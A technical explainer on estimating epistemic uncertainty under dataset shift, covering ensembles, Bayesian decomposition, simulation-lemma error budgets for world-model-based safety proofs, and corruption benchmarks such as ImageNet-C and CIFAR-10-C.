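# Benchmarks and metrics for epistemic uncertainty under dataset shift

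## Uncertainty estimates, dataset shift and world models

A machine-learning model can attach an estimate of uncertainty to each prediction. An image classifier may assign 95% probability to "frog" and spread the rest over other animals, and a program that predicts a robot's position one second from now may include a margin of error. These estimates matter most when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, because errors are more likely there and nobody has yet checked the model on such data. Researchers compare methods by running them on benchmarks (fixed datasets with an agreed test) and summarizing the results with metrics. One demanding use of these estimates is in mathematical proofs that a machine will behave safely, when those proofs rely on a learned model of the machine's surroundings.

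### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Take two coins. One has landed heads in very nearly half of a million tosses. The other comes from an unfamiliar workshop, may be lopsided, and nobody has ever tossed it. For both coins the sensible forecast of the next toss is 50% heads. A million more tosses of the fair coin would leave its forecast where it is, while a hundred tosses of the new coin might well move its forecast to 70%. The uncertainty about the fair coin is *aleatoric*: it comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data cannot remove it. The uncertainty about the untossed coin is partly *epistemic*: it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a purer case. Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone with no Swahili is at fifty-fifty,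 just as with the coin, and a dictionary ends the matter. (It means head.)

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what is measured. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome given the inputs, and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. Under that definition, the uncertainty in a fair die roll is entirely aleatoric if the inputs contain nothing about the throw, but none of it is aleatoric if they include every relevant physical quantity. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, accordingly treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a fact about the data. An engineer who assumes that aleatoric uncertainty can't be reduced may therefore give up on an error that one more sensor would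 fix.

### Kinds of dataset shift

The training data have a distribution $p(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and outcomes $y$. It factors into $p(x)$, how often each input occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$, how outcomes depend on inputs. *Dataset shift* is any difference between this distribution and that of the data the model is used on. *Covariate shift* is a change in $p(x)$ alone, while *concept shift* is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, with or without a change in $p(x)$. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is one drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution.

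The standard example of covariate shift comes from image classification. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and then blurred the test photographs. A blurred frog is still a frog, so blurring changes the pictures but not the relation between picture and label. They also ran the classifiers on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Both test sets consist of OOD inputs, but because the house numbers have no correct label, one can only check whether the classifier's confidence drops on them, whereas on the blurred photographs one can also count errors.

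Concept shift is easier to see in a wheeled robot that has learned how far it slides after locking its wheels at 2 metres per second. On dry concrete with a friction coefficient of 0.6, elementary mechanics gives $v^2 / 2\mu g$, or about 0.34 metres. If mopping leaves a soapy film that lowers the coefficient to 0.1, the robot slides about 2 metres. If the camera does not pick up the film, the speed, position and braking command still match the training data, so a detector that looks for unusual inputs would miss the change. If the robot also had a friction sensor, the wet aisle would produce an input value far outside the training range while the law of sliding stayed the same, and the concept shift would become a covariate shift. As with the die, the classification depends on which variables the model receives.

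### How one prediction becomes an uncertainty estimate

A standard classifier outputs probabilities, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that these capture only the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. An output of 50% could describe a coin known to be fair or a coin that has never been tossed. Most methods for estimating the epistemic part collect several models that are all plausible given the training data and measure how much their predictions for the same input differ.

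The simplest way to get several models is to train them separately, as in the *deep ensemble* that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network starts from different random weights and trains independently on the same data; they recommend five networks by default. The ensemble's forecast is the average of the members' probabilities. Plentiful training data push the members toward the same answer, but where data are sparse, the different starting weights can lead them to different answers. *Ensemble disagreement*, how much separately trained models differ on one input, therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of five requires five training runs and five evaluations for every prediction.

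*Monte Carlo dropout* produces varied predictions from a single network, so it needs only one training run. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each step, so that no prediction depends too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on. The same image then passes through the network many times, for example fifty, with different units off each time, and the outputs are treated as the predictions of an ensemble. Their spread depends on the fraction of units that the engineer chose to switch off. If that fraction is zero, all fifty outputs are identical, no matter how little the network has learned about the image.

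A *Bayesian posterior* is the principled version, which the two cheaper methods can at best approximate. One starts from a prior, a probability distribution $p(w)$ over all possible settings $w$ of the network's weights. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of those settings that explain the training data $D$ well, and the result is the posterior $p(w \mid D)$. The forecast averages over every setting in proportion to its posterior probability:

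$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

The integral is easy to compute for a coin with one unknown bias, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network with millions of weights. Practitioners instead fit a simpler distribution to the posterior or draw samples from it. Gillis and Trappenberg note that where researchers have used the computation needed for high-quality samples, the approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from them.

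Any of these methods allows one to divide the uncertainty of a forecast into parts. The usual measure is entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fifty-fifty one. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, used this split:

$$\underbrace{H[p(y \mid x, D)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid D)}\, H[p(y \mid x, w)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

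The left side is the entropy of the averaged forecast. The aleatoric term takes the entropy of each model's own forecast and averages those. What remains is the mutual information between outcome and weights, that is, how many bits about the right weights one would expect to gain by seeing the outcome. With an ensemble, an average over the members replaces the average over the posterior. In each row below the forecast is 50% heads:

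| Coin | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair for certain | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never tossed, every bias equally likely | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| The same coin after five heads and five tails | 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Either two-headed or two-tailed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose two networks forecast a coin toss. If both output 50% heads, the mutual information is zero. If one outputs 99% heads and the other 1%, it is 0.92 bits. If both output 99% heads, it is zero again, even if the coin always lands tails, because the formula measures how much the models disagree, regardless of their accuracy.

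For continuous quantities such as positions, Depeweg and colleagues give a counterpart with variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_w[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)] + \mathrm{Var}_w(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w])$$

They tested the entropy version on 7,500 random moves in wet-chicken, a toy environment where a canoeist drifts near a waterfall and returns to the start after going over it. Data were scarcest in one corner of the river, but the epistemic term peaked in a different corner, by the waterfall, where the sudden return to the start makes the motion harder to learn, so the estimate reflected more than a shortage of nearby data.

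### World models and guaranteed safe AI

The canoe model is a small *world model*, a model that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action, $p_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to systems as different as MuZero, which learned to plan in games without access to their rules, and Genie, which generates interactive environments. A *rollout* is a sequence of such predictions in which each predicted state becomes the next input. Errors compound over a rollout, which Zidan and colleagues list among the field's persistent problems. From the second step onward, the inputs are the model's own outputs, and if these drift away from the states in the training data, the rollout itself has caused a dataset shift, even though the environment has not changed.

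Safety proofs need a world model because whether a system's output is harmful depends on what it leads to in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. The *world model* describes how an AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, or at least a sound upper bound on the probability that it fails to. For a self-driving car, the specification is a ranked set of rules, and the world model covers the car's own parts, the road, the weather and other road users. Some of the model's components are learned. Monitors check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup takes over if they do not.

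Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot deliver this kind of assurance, since any test assumes that inputs in use will resemble the tested ones. They advise readers to assume that distributions will shift, partly because powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. They acknowledge that their own guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model has the robot stopping after 0.34 metres, a valid proof that it never hits a shelf one metre away gives no assurance in the soapy aisle, where that stopping distance no longer holds.

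Learned world models make this worse, because many learning methods are, in their words, "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations". They favour a Bayesian remedy, which keeps a distribution over many candidate world models and has the verifier take that spread into account. Exact computation is infeasible, but they expect neural networks that approximate the posterior to improve with more computing power. They also consider the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weaker guarantee, and that every other safety strategy also rests on assumptions about the world but leaves them unstated. That is a fair answer, but it makes the guarantee depend entirely on the uncertainty estimate, because a proof can account for a model's error only if there is a numerical bound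 on that error. A good accuracy score can't replace this bound. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors at any stage from observation to feedback can propagate into unsafe decisions.

Dalrymple launched ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m British research programme, around these ideas. Since May 2026 it has concentrated on tools for machine-checked proofs and on cybersecurity. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme changed focus because frontier AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI became less likely.

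### The missing ground truth

Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to test because they concern the gap between a model's forecast and the true $p(y \mid x)$, and we can observe only outcomes, not $p(y \mid x)$ itself. If a robot slides half a metre instead of the predicted 0.34, it may have hit an ordinary patch of dust, or the model may be wrong about the floor, and one slide is not enough to tell which. The exact figures for the coins have the same problem. The 0.28 bits followed from the assumption that every bias is equally likely. Someone convinced that workshops turn out nearly fair coins would compute a figure close to zero, also before any tosses, and no measurement of the coin would show which figure was the right epistemic uncertainty.

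Researchers can do better when they define the data-generating process themselves. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, drew data from a known curve that oscillates fast with almost no noise on the left and is smooth with a lot of noise on the right. A deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Its members all made the same mistake, so they disagreed little and the misfit was counted as noise. The aleatoric estimate was therefore too high and the epistemic estimate too low in the region where the model was wrong. The researchers then trained networks on 20 separate datasets, from 10 random starts each, to measure how much predictions vary with the data sampled. An ordinary ensemble of ten showed less variation because all its members share one dataset. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty, but a safety proof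 needs an upper bound.

Outside simulations of this kind, every metric measures a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Researchers check whether the estimate identifies OOD inputs, whether accuracy rises once they discard the most uncertain predictions, or whether stated confidence matches observed accuracy. They may also measure the model's regret, which is how far its loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor, but they usually have to estimate this too. Jiménez and colleagues object to judging estimates by such downstream tasks because a method can score well for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty. For example, success at identifying OOD inputs also depends on which shift the benchmark's designers chose.

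## What a safety proof needs from an error estimate

Suppose a verifier has used a learned world model to prove that a warehouse robot collides with a shelf in at most 1 of 10,000 runs. The real rate may be higher because the model is imperfect. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning theory, uses the model's error to bound how much higher the rate can be. It also shows what kind of error estimate a proof can use.

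### The simulation lemma

The original simulation lemma is due to Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their algorithm explores an unknown environment, counts how often each action leads from one state to another, and plans with the estimated probabilities. A plan's payoff in the estimated model is within $\varepsilon$ of its payoff in the environment if every transition probability is accurate to within a tolerance proportional to the square of $\varepsilon / (NTG)$, where $N$ is the number of states, $T$ the number of steps and $G$ the largest possible payoff. Doubling the number of states therefore makes the tolerance four times smaller. According to Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, later work replaced this entry-by-entry condition with one on the whole distribution over next states. That form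 is easier to derive and better suited to safety proofs.

It uses the *total variation distance* (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It relies mainly on the fact that if a function assigns every outcome a number between 0 and 1, the function's averages under two distributions differ by at most their TV.

Let $P$ be the true dynamics, $\hat P$ the model, $\pi$ the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and $H$ the number of steps. Harm means entering a forbidden state at any step. Assume that the robot then stays there, so that the final state is forbidden exactly when harm has occurred. The probability of harm is $p$ under the true dynamics and $\hat p$ under the model.

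Now replace the model with reality one step at a time. Let $p_k$ be the harm probability when the first $k$ steps follow the true dynamics and the remaining steps follow the model. Then $p_0 = \hat p$ and $p_H = p$, and the gap between them is a sum of small changes:

$$p - \hat p = \sum_{k=1}^{H} (p_k - p_{k-1})$$

Each change concerns a single step. In both $p_k$ and $p_{k-1}$, the robot arrives at step $k$ after $k-1$ true steps, so its state there has the same distribution. After step $k$ both follow the model, so the chance of ending in harm depends only on the next state $s'$. Call it $\hat h_k(s')$. It is a probability and lies between 0 and 1, so the property above applies:

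$$p_k - p_{k-1} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\,\hat h_k(s') - \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\,\hat h_k(s')\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid s_k, a_k), \hat P(\cdot \mid s_k, a_k)\big)\Big]$$

Adding up the $H$ steps gives the lemma:

$$p \le \hat p + \sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi, P}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot \mid s_k, a_k), \hat P(\cdot \mid s_k, a_k)\big)\Big]$$

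The outer expectation is over the states and actions that the policy reaches under the true dynamics. Starting the replacement from the last step instead of the first gives an expectation over the states that the policy reaches in the model. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) proves this second version for any total reward between 0 and 1, which includes harm probability as a special case. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) shows that a sum of the same kind, with extra terms for errors in modelling the sensors, also bounds the distance between the two distributions over entire trajectories. The specification can therefore concern anything that happens during a trajectory, such as driving fast near a person.

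### A budget of 1 in 10,000

Suppose the specification tolerates harm in 2 of 10,000 runs, and each run has 1,000 steps. The verifier has shown that the rate in the model is at most 1 in 10,000, which leaves another 1 in 10,000 for the model's error. The sum in the lemma has 1,000 terms, so the average one-step distance may be at most

$$\frac{10^{-4}}{1000} = 10^{-7},$$

or 1 in 10 million.

Lobel and Parr's sharper version of the lemma barely relaxes this number. It tracks the overlap, the probability mass that the two distributions share, instead of adding up differences. If the one-step distance is at most $\delta$ in every state, at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the overlap remains after each step, and after $H$ steps the distance is at most $1 - (1-\delta)^H$. For $\delta = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps this gives 0.63, whereas the plain sum gives 1, which is uninformative because the distance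 can't exceed 1. But for $\delta = 10^{-7}$, the range a safety proof would need, the two results differ by only 0.005%.

Lobel and Parr also show that their bound is the tightest possible without extra assumptions. In their example, one environment stays in a state forever, while the other has a small probability at each step of moving from that state to an absorbing one. The warehouse equivalent would be a floor hatch that is missing from the model and opens under the robot once in 10 million steps. The model predicts no harm, but the robot falls through in 1 of 10,000 runs.

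Confirming with 95% confidence that such a hatch opens so rarely takes about 30 million steps without an incident, or 30,000 runs. The same number of incident-free runs would be enough to show directly, with no world model, that the robot fails in fewer than 1 of 10,000 runs. The model therefore helps only if its error estimate can draw on more than counts, such as known physics, or if one estimate can serve many policies and specifications.

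Total variation also penalises errors that are irrelevant to harm. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television playing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static is wrong about every frame, yet it can predict the payoff of every policy perfectly. The derivation above discards information about which errors matter to harm when it replaces $\hat h_k$, which is specific to the harm in question, with a distance that covers all events. A proof that kept $\hat h_k$ could tolerate a much larger distance, but it would need a new error estimate for each specification.

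### Errors in near-deterministic systems

Total variation can't distinguish small errors from large ones when the dynamics are nearly deterministic, as they are for most machines. Suppose the robot slides exactly 0.340 metres after locking its wheels, and the model predicts 0.341. The event "stops at 0.340" has probability 1 in reality and 0 in the model, so the distance is 1, the largest possible value. It would also be 1 if the model had predicted a slide of 50 metres. A single step with this error exceeds the budget by a factor of 10,000.

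Random noise helps only a little. If the true and predicted stopping points both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the total variation distance is about 0.4 times the offset between their means in millimetres. A total variation distance of 1 in 10 million then allows an offset of 0.25 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom.

Dann and colleagues likewise consider total variation too strong for continuous states. They prefer the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the two stopping points, it is 1 millimetre.

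A proof can work with errors of this kind if it tracks how far the predicted and true states drift apart. Let $f$ be the true function from one state to the next, with the policy's choice of action built in, and $\hat f$ the model's version. Two numbers are needed. The first, $e$, bounds the one-step error, so $\|\hat f(s) - f(s)\| \le e$. The other, the *Lipschitz constant* $L$, limits how fast $f$ can pull two states apart: if they start a distance $d$ from each other, they are at most $Ld$ apart one step later. Let $d_t$ be the gap between the predicted state $\hat s_t$ and the true state $s_t$. Then

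$$d_{t+1} = \|\hat f(\hat s_t) - f(s_t)\| \le \|\hat f(\hat s_t) - f(\hat s_t)\| + \|f(\hat s_t) - f(s_t)\| \le e + L d_t$$

The model adds a fresh error $e$ at every step, and the dynamics stretch the old gap by up to $L$. Starting from $d_0 = 0$, this gives

$$d_H \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

for $L \neq 1$, and $eH$ for $L = 1$. Asadi, Misra and Littman published a bound of this type in 2018. One can also split the gap the other way round. In that case $L$ belongs to the model, where engineers can examine it, and $e$ must hold at the states the robot really passes through.

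With a one-step error of 1 millimetre ($e = 0.001$), the possible gap grows as follows:

| Lipschitz constant $L$ | Gap after 50 steps | Gap after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.018 m | 0.02 m |
| 1 | 0.05 m | 1 m |
| 1.05 | 0.21 m | $3 \times 10^{19}$ m |

The last entry is about 3,000 light-years, which is too large a bound to be useful. A proof over 1,000 steps therefore requires a way to limit the gap. A feedback controller that steers the robot back to its planned path can bring $L$ below 1, and then the gap never exceeds $e/(1-L)$. Alternatively, the robot can measure its true position every 50 steps and start a new prediction from there.

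Collisions are a problem for this method because a robot that clips the corner of a shelf ends up in a very different place from one that barely misses it, so no moderate $L$ covers both. But a proof that the robot never touches a shelf needs $L$ only for the motion before any contact.

### How a safety margin absorbs the error

If the true state is always within 0.21 metres of the predicted one, the robot is safe on any route whose predicted clearance always exceeds 0.21 metres. A route with 0.25 metres of predicted clearance passes this test, and one with 0.15 metres fails it, though it may well be safe. In general, let $\nu(s)$ be a safety function that is positive in safe states, $L_\nu$ its Lipschitz constant, $r$ the error radius and $\hat s_t$ the predicted state at step $t$. The proof must then show $\nu(\hat s_t) > L_\nu r$ at every step.

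Another way is to build the radius into the world model, which then outputs a ball of possible next states instead of a point. The verifier has to check the whole ball. This fits Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI, under which the world model should over-approximate the system's possible effects where feasible.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) applies such a margin while a simulated robot is running. Before each risky move, the program predicts the outcomes of several candidate actions and looks for one with $\nu > 2 L_\nu \Gamma$. If none qualifies, it takes the action with the best score. Conformal prediction sets the radius $\Gamma$ from errors on earlier data. The factor of 2 is needed because the program predicts both the robot's state and its surroundings, and each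 prediction may be off by $\Gamma$. The program usually looks only one or two steps ahead, since errors compound over longer predictions.

Kwon and colleagues use a target failure rate of 2% per step for the radius in their experiments. They prove that if the radius meets this target and a safe action always exists, the long-run rate of safety violations is also at most 2%, which permits 20 violations over 1,000 steps. The budget of 1 in 10,000 requires a radius that fails at most once in 10 million steps, which is 200,000 times less often. The strict limit that used to apply to the size of the error now applies to how often the stated radius may be wrong.

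An error estimate for the whole run suits a safety proof better than a separate estimate for each step. If the errors at all 1,000 steps stay within their radii in all but 1 of 10,000 runs, the proof doesn't have to divide its allowed failure probability among the steps.

A useful bound has to be reasonably tight as well as valid. A radius of 10 metres would be just as valid as one of 0.21 metres, but the robot could no longer enter any aisle.

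### Whose states count

The lemma averages the error over the states that the deployed policy visits, so a model's errors on the loading ramp don't count if the robot never goes there. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) uses this fact and requires accuracy only for the one policy it evaluates. The Lipschitz bound is stricter in one respect, because $e$ must hold at every state along the way, not just on average.

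A safety proof can't rely on an error averaged over a test set, because the robot may spend its run in states where the error is much higher. Suppose 1 in 1,000 test states lies in a narrow aisle, where the one-step total variation distance is 1 in 10,000, and the model is perfect everywhere else. The test average is then 1 in 10 million, which just meets the per-step budget. But if the robot spends its whole run in that aisle, the sum over 1,000 steps is 0.1, a thousand times the budget for the run.

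Dann and colleagues measure this mismatch with a *coverage constant* $\kappa$, chosen so that no policy under consideration visits any state-action pair more than $\kappa$ times as often as it occurs in the data. Their bound multiplies the average error on the data by $\kappa$. For the narrow aisle, $\kappa$ is at least 1,000. If the data contain nothing from the aisle, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the bound provides no guarantee.

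They also ran an experiment in which choosing by average error would select the model that is worse where motion is hardest to predict. They trained models of five simulated machines on data that under-represented these sensitive regions, such as joint limits and ground contact, then tested them on the whole state space. For a pendulum, standard training gave an average error of 0.055, while their own method, which seeks out data where the model is weak, gave 0.076. In the sensitive regions, however, standard training gave an error of 0.178, more than twice the 0.081 from their method.

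### Policy-induced shift

So far we have assumed a fixed policy. In practice, engineers often train the policy inside the world model, which makes matters worse because the optimiser favours policies that score well in the model, including those that do so only because the model is wrong.

If 1,000 routes through the warehouse each have a true harm probability of 1%, and the model predicts the correct risk for 999 of them but zero risk for the last, its average error is 0.001 percentage points. An optimiser that minimises predicted harm will always pick the misjudged route, where the error is 1 percentage point.

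Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a main corridor and then discovers a promising shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts use it, and the training data contain no forklifts. This is an example of *policy-induced shift*, a change in the distribution of states and actions caused by a change of policy. It is a covariate shift, since the environment's dynamics stay the same. Delgrange points out that current estimators of model error often assume a fixed data distribution, an assumption that fails as soon as the policy changes.

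Dann and colleagues measured the effect on four standard control tasks. They gathered data with a reward-seeking policy, fitted a model to the data in the usual way, trained a new policy only inside that model and then ran it in the original environment. The new policy failed to achieve meaningful performance in three of the four tasks. They then gathered data with a policy whose reward was the model's one-step error, which steered it towards flaws an optimiser might exploit. Policies trained in the resulting models came close to optimal in all four tasks.

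They also prove that, under smoothness assumptions, the gap between predicted and true payoff for any policy is at most a constant times the largest total error that any policy can collect in this way. In principle, this is the kind of bound a verifier needs. But computing it requires finding the policy with the largest total error. A search may well miss that policy and return a figure that is too low, and a proof that used that figure would be unsound.

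A simpler remedy is to freeze the policy after training and measure the model's error on fresh data from that policy, but collecting this data requires running an unverified robot in a real warehouse. The other version of the lemma, which *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) also uses, partly avoids this problem. It averages the error over the states that the policy visits in the model, which engineers can find from rollouts before the robot moves. They can then set up those situations under supervision and compare each prediction with what happens.

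Even the right states are not enough if the dynamics themselves change, as on the soapy floor. The $P$ in the lemma is the true dynamics on the day of use, whereas any test took place earlier, under $P_{\text{test}}$. For any state and action, the distances satisfy

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, \hat P) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, P_{\text{test}}) + \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{test}}, \hat P)$$

Test data provide information only about the last term. The other term requires something else, such as a sensor that detects soap or an assumed limit on how slippery the floor can get.

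### The requirements

An error estimate can support a safety proof if it meets six requirements:

1. It is an upper bound on the error. A typical or average value is too low in many individual cases.
2. Its units are ones the specification can use, such as metres or a probability of harm. A score that only ranks inputs from familiar to strange has no place in the inequality.
3. It holds on the states that the deployed policy visits, even if the policy was optimised against the model.
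4. It covers the whole trajectory, including the growth of errors from step to step.
5. It has a stated probability of failing, and that probability fits the budget. In the example this is 1 in 10,000 per run or 1 in 10 million per step.
6. It remains valid under the shift between the data behind the estimate and the conditions of use.

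## Benchmarks built from corrupted and naturally shifted data

Testing uncertainty estimates under dataset shift requires data that differ from the training data. Some benchmarks use corrupted copies of existing test data, such as photographs with added fog. Others use data from a time or place that the training set does not cover.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

ImageNet is a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers have used for over a decade to train and compare image classifiers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced *ImageNet-C*, a benchmark made from ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which are not used in training. It contains 75 corrupted copies of each photograph, one for each of 15 corruption types at five severities. The types cover noise (such as the grain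 of a picture taken in poor light), blur, weather, and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Where possible, the corruption varies between photographs, so the fog in one differs from the fog in another. *CIFAR-10-C* is made in the same way from the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

Each corrupted copy keeps the label of its original, so the benchmark needs no new labelling. Since the corruption is the only difference between the copy and the original, it must have caused any additional error. This produces a covariate shift whose severity the tester controls.

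Hendrycks and Dietterich score accuracy, not uncertainty. For a classifier $f$ and a corruption type $c$, they add up the error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The average over the 15 types is the *mean corruption error*. ResNet-50, a later network, scores 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted pictures. On clean pictures it makes only 55% as many (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so its relative advantage is smaller on corrupted pictures.

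Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because fog at severity 3 does more damage than brightness at severity 3. Severity levels only rank the copies within one corruption type. The average gives each type the same weight, however rare it is outside the benchmark. They present their score as a measure of average-case performance, in contrast to adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst possible small change to an image. A safety proof is closer to the adversarial case because it needs an upper bound.

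Corrupting an image can make its labels wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added artificial clouds to satellite images when testing models that classify a whole image, but not when testing models that label every pixel. In one of the pixel datasets, the labels mark real clouds, so adding an artificial cloud would have made them wrong.

Heavy corruption also destroys information. A photograph obscured by dense fog may fit several classes equally well, and no amount of training data would determine which is correct. Part of the uncertainty a good classifier should report is therefore aleatoric, so a benchmark that rewards uncertainty under corruption does not test epistemic uncertainty alone.

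### The 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods

Ovadia and colleagues used these corruptions, with 16 types at five severities each, to compare uncertainty estimates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The methods included a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble of ten networks, variational inference (which fits a simple distribution to the Bayesian posterior) and *temperature scaling*.

Temperature scaling corrects a network's confidence after training. A classifier computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

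$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

An ordinary classifier has $T = 1$. The engineer picks the $T$ that best fits held-out data from the training distribution. A value above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, so the network becomes less confident but still chooses the same class. The engineer then applies the same $T$ to every picture, clear or foggy.

The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A quarter of the corrupted settings have an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter have one above the upper quartile.

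| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

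On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling does better than the ensemble at the lower quartile of error but much worse at the upper quartile. It works on clean data and under mild corruption, but its error grows quickly as corruption increases. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. To test whether the ensemble did better only because it has more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single networks. This did not improve calibration under medium or strong corruption.

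The ranking was less stable on other data. Variational inference did best on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but was hard to train on larger tasks. On a dataset of advertising clicks, Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing categorical entries with random ones. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the plain network's 0.097, and dropout's was lower, at 0.085.

Two things limit this study's use in a safety case. Even the ensemble's confidence was off by more than 11 percentage points in a quarter of the CIFAR-10 settings. The ECE figures also cover only the ensemble's averaged forecast, so they do not show whether disagreement among its members is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

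### Do the 2019 results hold for newer networks?

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established image classifiers (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On clean ImageNet images, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, whereas the Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. As corruption became more severe, the ECE of the established networks rose, as in 2019, but the ECE of the newer ones fell.

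Hekler and colleagues trace this apparent improvement to two errors that partly cancel. For example, a network might classify 90% of clean pictures correctly with an average confidence of 80%. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 75% and its confidence to 76%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1, even though confidence fell by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. If an engineer had first corrected the underconfidence by adding 10 points, the gap would be zero on clean pictures and 11 points on corrupted ones.

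Temperature scaling has much the same effect in the experiments. It cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean images from 0.094 to 0.016, but it made EVA's calibration worse under strong corruption, raising ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. The 2019 warning about temperature scaling still applies, even though newer networks are miscalibrated in the opposite direction on clean data.

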